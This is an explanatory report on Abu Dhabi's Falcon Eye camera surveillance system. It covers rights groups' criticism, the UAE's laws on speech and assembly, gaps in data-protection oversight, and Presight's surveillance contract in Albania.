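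The Safe City department's best-documented work in 2026 is a weather-warning system. *From AI-powered CCTV to robot assistants, Abu Dhabi spotlights future of security* (Alzaabi and Alobthani, 2026) describes how sensors on the city's speed-radar network detect fog and sandstorms. AI analyses the readings and automatically lowers speed limits, switches on warning lights and sends alerts to phones. It also uses past data to predict bad weather, so that drivers slow down before they reach it.

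The department has shown its systems to several official visitors this year, including, according to Aletihad, a committee on border-crossing security in July and a Bahraini delegation in November. Al Bayan's account of the prosecutors' visit that month links the department's work to a police priority called "proactive security". The force's new five-year strategy also includes that priority, along with a "smart" road security system, according to Aletihad's *شرطة أبوظبي تطلق خطتها الاستراتيجية 2026–2030 لتعزيز ريادة الإمارة عالمياً في الأمن* (2026).

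No source connects any of this 2026 work to Falcon Eye. The closest is Milipol (2026), which places Falcon Eye "within a broader safe-city framework" but does not mention Presight or the police department. The federal website says Abu Dhabi Police use Falcon Eye, so the department may well use the same cameras for this work.

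## The human-rights case and the trade in surveillance technology

Rights groups have criticised surveillance in the UAE for years, but they have written very little about Falcon Eye. The cameras they discuss are usually Dubai's, and in the cases of imprisonment they describe, the evidence usually came from a phone or a social media account.

### What the groups say about Falcon Eye

On 30 November 2023, as the COP28 climate summit opened in Dubai, Human Rights Watch warned delegates that the authorities would be watching them. Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2023) describes Oyoon as a network that connects cameras to databases of face photos and can track people across Dubai. It mentions Falcon Eye in only one sentence: "A similar system, Falcon Eye, was also developed in Abu Dhabi." The group did not explain how similar the two systems are, so the sentence is not evidence that Falcon Eye matches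 faces on the same scale.

In December 2021, SMEX, a digital-rights group in Beirut, urged people to boycott the Israeli pavilion at the Dubai Expo. Its article, republished by Global Voices (2021), cited Falcon Eye as an early case of Israeli surveillance technology reaching the UAE. SMEX relied on Middle East Eye for the system's history and treated AGT's role as settled, though the evidence does not settle it.

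Two other critics make a similar point. The campaigner Joe Odell called Falcon Eye "Israeli-installed" in *Inside the dark web of the UAE's surveillance state*, a 2018 opinion piece in Middle East Eye. Tariq Dana, an academic in Doha, wrote in MERIP's journal in 2025 that an Israeli contractor had "steered" the project. Dana also says Oyoon launched after the 2020 Abraham Accords, which opened relations between Israel and several Arab states, but Oyoon was already running by then.

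Most groups that have written about the UAE since 2025 leave Falcon Eye out:

- The European Centre for Democracy and Human Rights discusses Oyoon at some length in ECDHR's *The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, which is undated but cites a 2025 report. It does not name Falcon Eye.
- Access Now, a digital-rights group, lists its work on the country up to May 2026 on Access Now's *Region* page, and none of the titles names the system.
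- Freedom House, an American group that scores countries on their liberties, does not mention it in the shortened 2025 edition of Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* or in Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). The fuller 2024 edition refers to monitoring of public spaces and cites Odell's article in a footnote.

Amnesty International has criticised cameras at COP28, but that conference was in Dubai, not Abu Dhabi. Dubai's Oyoon programme probably gets more attention than Falcon Eye because Dubai's police and rulers have boasted about it, citing arrest figures and camera counts that critics can quote.

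The groups argue more broadly that people censor themselves because cameras identify them in public, the law punishes criticism and unauthorised gatherings, and no independent body checks what the authorities do with the footage. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and for Abu Dhabi the evidence is much better on the law than on the cameras.

### Can the cameras identify people?

Human Rights Watch said that Dubai's cameras could identify every visitor from data taken at customs. Nobody has shown that Falcon Eye can do this, and it is still unclear how many of its cameras can match faces.

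Industry analysts told BuzzFeed News in 2019 that facial recognition was probably already in wider use in Dubai and Abu Dhabi than the authorities had disclosed, but this was an informed guess. *AI Surveillance in United Arab Emirates Raises Stakes for Business Resilience* (2025), from the risk consultancy Crisis24, also associates Falcon Eye with facial recognition, but Crisis24 sells advice to companies worried about risk and is not a first-hand source on how the system works.

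Some critics worry more about facial recognition misidentifying people than about it identifying them correctly. Arab Center Washington DC's *The Landscape of Surveillance in the Gulf* notes that the software makes more errors with darker-skinned women, and argues that it may therefore flag them for "suspicious" behaviour more often. This argument conflates matching faces with detecting behaviour such as loitering, which may not involve faces at all. False matches are still a serious concern in a country where, by the centre's figure, migrant workers make up 88 percent of residents. A worker whom the police stop by mistake may have little chance of redress, and the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *UAE* notes that non-citizens risk deportation if they take part in online advocacy.

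### What does the law punish?

The 2021 cybercrime law allows life imprisonment for using the internet to advocate changing the system of government. It also bans anything that may "offend a foreign state". Under the earlier version of the law, courts convicted people for ordinary criticism. Human Rights Watch cites Ahmed Etoum, a Jordanian who was sentenced to ten years in prison in 2020 for Facebook posts about Jordan's royal family.

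The UAE was jailing critics before Falcon Eye existed. According to DAWN's *The Outsized Role of Surveillance Technology in the Israel-UAE Abraham Accords*, the authorities arrested 54 political and human-rights activists in 2012. A court convicted 53 people in a mass trial in July 2024, and another court rejected all their appeals in March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UAE 24 defendants sentenced to life imprisonment* (2025) describes the charges as based solely on peaceful activity. The official charge against Ahmed Mansoor, the best-known defendant, was helping to run a secret terrorist organisation.

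The law on gatherings is just as strict, and a 2024 case comes closest to showing what happens when people break it on Abu Dhabi's streets. On Friday 19 July, Bangladeshi residents marched in several Emirati cities in support of student protesters at home. JURIST's *HRW labels conviction of Bangladesh protesters by UAE court ‘unjust’* (2024) lists Abu Dhabi among the cities. The attorney general announced an investigation on Saturday. Human Rights Watch's *UAE unjust convictions follow Bangladesh protests* (2024) and JURIST report that on Sunday the Abu Dhabi Federal Court of Appeal convicted 57 people, sentencing three to life, one to 11 years and the other 53 to 10 years each.

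The state news agency accused the marchers of rioting and ignoring police orders to disperse. According to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights*, Amnesty and Human Rights Watch reviewed footage from several of the protests and saw only peaceful gatherings, chanting and marching. The president pardoned all 57 in September, and the authorities began to deport them.

ADMCC had said in 2016 that Falcon Eye would watch for "human assemblies", so the protests were the kind of event it was meant to detect. But the press reports of the trial do not mention the system. Virgin Radio Dubai's *Three Bangladeshi nationals given life in prison*, which follows the state agency's text, describes confessions, one witness and an accusation that the defendants had filmed the marches and put the videos online. The National's *Three Bangladeshis given life sentences and 54 more jailed*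 (2024) adds that 30 prosecutors worked on the case and that the court-appointed defence lawyer argued there was not enough evidence. The police had about two days to identify 57 people and could well have used street cameras, but they could also have used the protesters' own videos or arrested people on the spot.

The UAE does not always respond this way. In May 2022 hundreds of Deliveroo riders in Dubai went on strike over pay and conditions. Strikes are illegal in the UAE, but Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates* found no sign that the authorities had disrupted this one.

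### Has anyone gone to prison because of Falcon Eye?

Prosecutors are not known to have used Falcon Eye footage against a critic. This is only weak evidence that they haven't, because nobody has published a systematic search of Emirati court records, and judges hear many political cases in private. In the cases that rights groups describe in most detail, however, the evidence came from other sources.

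According to Human Rights Watch, Mansoor's 2018 conviction relied on material taken from his phone after it was infected with Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program. The Arab Center reports that the evidence against him in the later trial came from emails and WhatsApp messages, some of them to Human Rights Watch and Amnesty. A court jailed the Jordanian journalist Tayseer al-Najjar over old Facebook posts. In its judgment, the court also cited remarks he had allegedly made to his wife by phone, but did not explain how the authorities got records of the calls.

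These cases suggest that phones endanger Emirati critics more than cameras do. Mansoor seems to have thought so too. Nicholas McGeehan, a former Human Rights Watch researcher, told BuzzFeed News that Mansoor would leave his phone at home and meet people in hotel lobbies. Hotel lobbies are full of cameras. A camera can still identify the person he met, and investigators could use that lead without showing the footage in court.

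### Who checks how the authorities use the footage?

The UAE's first general data protection law, the *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021), does not cover Falcon Eye. Article 2 exempts government data, government entities that control or process personal data, and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. ADMCC is a government body, so the second exemption alone would cover it.

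Without the exemption, the law would apply quite well to cameras. The law treats a person's image as personal data and facial images used for identification as biometric data. Anyone who collects such data must have a specific purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete or anonymise the data once the purpose is over.

Suppose a shopping mall records a customer. The mall is a private company, so these rules should cover the recording while the mall holds it, unless the mall is in a free zone with its own data law. The mall probably doesn't need the customer's consent, because the law waives consent where other legislation requires the processing, and Abu Dhabi requires malls to have cameras. If ADMCC then takes a copy, the rules no longer apply to that copy. A private contractor that analyses the footage for ADMCC might seem to be covered, but it would be handling government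 data, which is exempt whoever holds it. (The law's list of definitions does not include "government data".)

Even the part of the law that covers private companies was slow to take effect. The government was supposed to issue detailed regulations within six months, but according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in UAE*, it had still not done so by 6 January 2025, more than three years after the law. Once the regulations are out, companies get another six months to comply. According to Legal Wires' *Federal Decree Establishing of the Emirates Data Office*, the regulator, the UAE Data Office, is affiliated with the cabinet, so it is hardly independent of the government.

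Freedom House calls it "unclear" whether government surveillance has any meaningful legal oversight, while ECDHR says AI policing in the UAE has no independent audits and no procedure for challenging an algorithm's mistakes. The Arab Center adds that the Gulf states' codes on ethical AI exempt security uses. A court could in principle review how the police obtained footage, but Freedom House does not consider the judiciary independent, and a defendant can't contest a camera alert unless someone discloses it.

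At COP28, the authorities did agree to limit who could see camera footage. The conference organisers told the Associated Press that only the UN's security department could see data from cameras in the Blue Zone, where delegates negotiated. Footage from outside the zone stayed with the Emirati security services, Gambrell reports in *At UN climate talks, cameras are everywhere*. The organisers called suggestions of privacy breaches "unfounded". They did at least say who could see the footage, which ADMCC did not do when it launched Falcon Eye.

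The trade press has begun to raise the issue as well. In September 2026 Milipol, which runs a trade show for companies selling security equipment, described data retention, audit trails, human review and proportionality as "operational requirements". It did not say whether Falcon Eye meets any of them.

### Do people censor themselves?

People in the UAE censor themselves, partly because of surveillance. Freedom House's 2024 report gives the country zero out of four for how freely people can express their views, and says that virtually nobody speaks out on politics. Human Rights Watch says that no independent civil society is left in the country.

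It is much harder to show that cameras make people stay quiet. Somebody who stays quiet in Abu Dhabi may be afraid of spyware, informers, deportation or a ten-year sentence, and none of the groups has tried to measure the effects of these fears separately. Comparing how people behaved before and after July 2016 would help, but political speech was already dangerous by then.

The best direct evidence comes from COP28. More than 12,000 Presight cameras covered the site of almost 4.5 square kilometres, about 2,700 per square kilometre. Gambrell saw activists turn their identity badges around during demonstrations and try to stay out of photographs. Joey Shea of Human Rights Watch said she and her colleagues always assumed that "someone is watching, someone is listening". Marta Schaaf of Amnesty found COP28 worse than the previous summit in Egypt, where the intimidation had been open. She said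 people in Dubai were left "wondering and kind of paranoid".

Visiting activists in Dubai are not typical residents of Abu Dhabi, and about 500 people did join a protest at the summit. But the activists' behaviour shows that people respond to what they think the cameras can do, so the uncertainty about Falcon Eye's abilities does little to weaken this part of the argument. A system that recognises few faces could still keep people away from a demonstration if they believe it recognises everyone, and the suppliers' publicity encourages that belief.

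The official defence of Falcon Eye relies on deterrence. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for artificial intelligence, told Gulf News in 2019 that the country had "no ambition to do this for the sake of surveillance" and wanted to have the safest city on earth. CityLab (2016) attributes Abu Dhabi's reputation for safety to would-be criminals knowing they will probably be caught. Whether such deterrence is a benefit depends on what the law forbids. Emirati law forbids protesting with a placard as well as theft, so cameras that deter thieves can also deter protesters.

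The evidence for the safety claim is also thin. Presight claims in its marketing material that its system "identified and prevented thousands of incidents" at the Dubai Expo and that no visitor suffered an assault or attack. It does not explain how it counted the incidents it says were prevented. The case for traffic cameras is more plausible, since a plate reader can catch a speeding driver without recording anyone's political views. But better traffic enforcement does not answer the complaint about oversight, because ADMCC could fine drivers for using the hard shoulder and still publish rules on who sees the footage.

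### Foreign companies selling to the UAE

Foreign companies other than Falcon Eye's suppliers were also interested in the Emirati market. At a government-organised AI conference in Dubai in 2019, BuzzFeed News found Huawei, Hikvision and SenseTime from China, IBM from the United States and BriefCam from Israel promoting video analysis. SenseTime demonstrated software that counts a crowd and flags "abnormal behavior", including too many people in one place. The software's functions are close to the assembly monitoring ADMCC had announced three years earlier, but there is no evidence that ADMCC bought it.

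The suppliers' assurances were fairly weak. BriefCam said it expected customers to follow applicable laws and uphold civil rights. The two expectations conflict in the UAE, where the authorities use some of those laws to jail people for Facebook posts. IBM said it had processes to make sure its clients were consistent with its values, while its representative at the conference said the company would like to sell to Emirati police and security services.

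Dana argues that the Abraham Accords brought this trade into the open and made the UAE a place to resell Israeli technology. He quotes the Emirati co-director of Black Wall Global, a joint venture, as saying that an Israeli firm with a local partner could "basically be sold as an Emirati company". Dana describes the venture's business as spyware and cyber weapons, not cameras, but a seller's country of registration may still be a poor guide to where its technology came from.

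### Presight's contract in Albania

The UAE now sells surveillance systems too. In the best-documented recent deal, Presight is to equip 20 cities in Albania. The company also has an agreement with Abu Dhabi Police.

Albania's interior ministry signed a letter of intent during a visit by the UAE's president in February 2025, and Presight announced a full contract in December. Middle East AI News' *Presight wins multi-year Albania Smart Nation AI contract* lists 2,239 plate-reading cameras, 2,602 cameras that can turn and zoom, 3,816 police body cameras, and 100 smart radars. It gives the initial price as $118.5 million.

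Alfapress' *Smart City"/ $140 million in debt*, an Albanian report based on work by the fact-checking site Faktoje, gives $140 million including VAT. The two figures agree, because the budget it publishes adds up to exactly $118.5 million before tax:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware and infrastructure | $62.4 million |
| Software licences | $31 million |
| Four years of maintenance | $17.1 million |
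| Professional services | $8 million |

Albania is paying with a loan from the Abu Dhabi Fund for Development, so the emirate's government is financing a foreign purchase from an Abu Dhabi company. The original estimate was $60 million. In reply to a freedom-of-information request, the interior ministry said the project came from a cooperation agreement with Abu Dhabi on organised crime and security, according to IoT M2M Council's *Tirana to adopt surveillance infrastructure*.

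The arguments in Albania resemble those in the UAE. TVP World's *Albania’s Smart City project triggers surveillance fears* reports that Albanian officials promise less crime and better traffic flow. Digital-rights advocates told the Tirana Times that the government had not explained how it would store and use the data.

No source shows that the Albanian system derives from Falcon Eye. The closest evidence is Presight's own announcement, in which the company promises to use "lessons learnt" from AI infrastructure "across Abu Dhabi and the UAE". Those lessons could include Falcon Eye, but Presight also ran the cameras at the Dubai Expo site and sells its own police software. Like Falcon Eye, the Albanian system has plate readers and video feeding a command centre, but most Safe City projects have these too.

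### Do export rules cover camera software?

Export rules have had more effect on spyware than on cameras. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put two Israeli spyware firms, NSO Group and Candiru, on its Entity List. The list mainly restricts what others may send to the firms, such as American software and components, although SMEX describes it as a limit on what the firms may export. SMEX expected the firms to carry on under different names.

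The Entity List targets particular companies rather than video analytics in general. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use exports covers cyber-surveillance, which it defines as equipment specially designed for covert surveillance through information and telecommunications systems. Some facial recognition software might meet that definition, but a visible street camera or a program that detects cars on the hard shoulder does not fit it easily. Neither measure clearly applies to a sale from Abu Dhabi to Albania, although American rules can apply to American parts when a company re-exports them.

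Governments have put pressure on this trade mainly for strategic reasons, as Israel reportedly did when it blocked the drone sale to Abu Dhabi. In 2023 the head of G42, the Abu Dhabi group that Presight came from, said the group would cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because American partners such as Microsoft and OpenAI were concerned. US lawmakers reportedly have reservations about Presight's work in Albania, also because of suspected links to Chinese technology firms.
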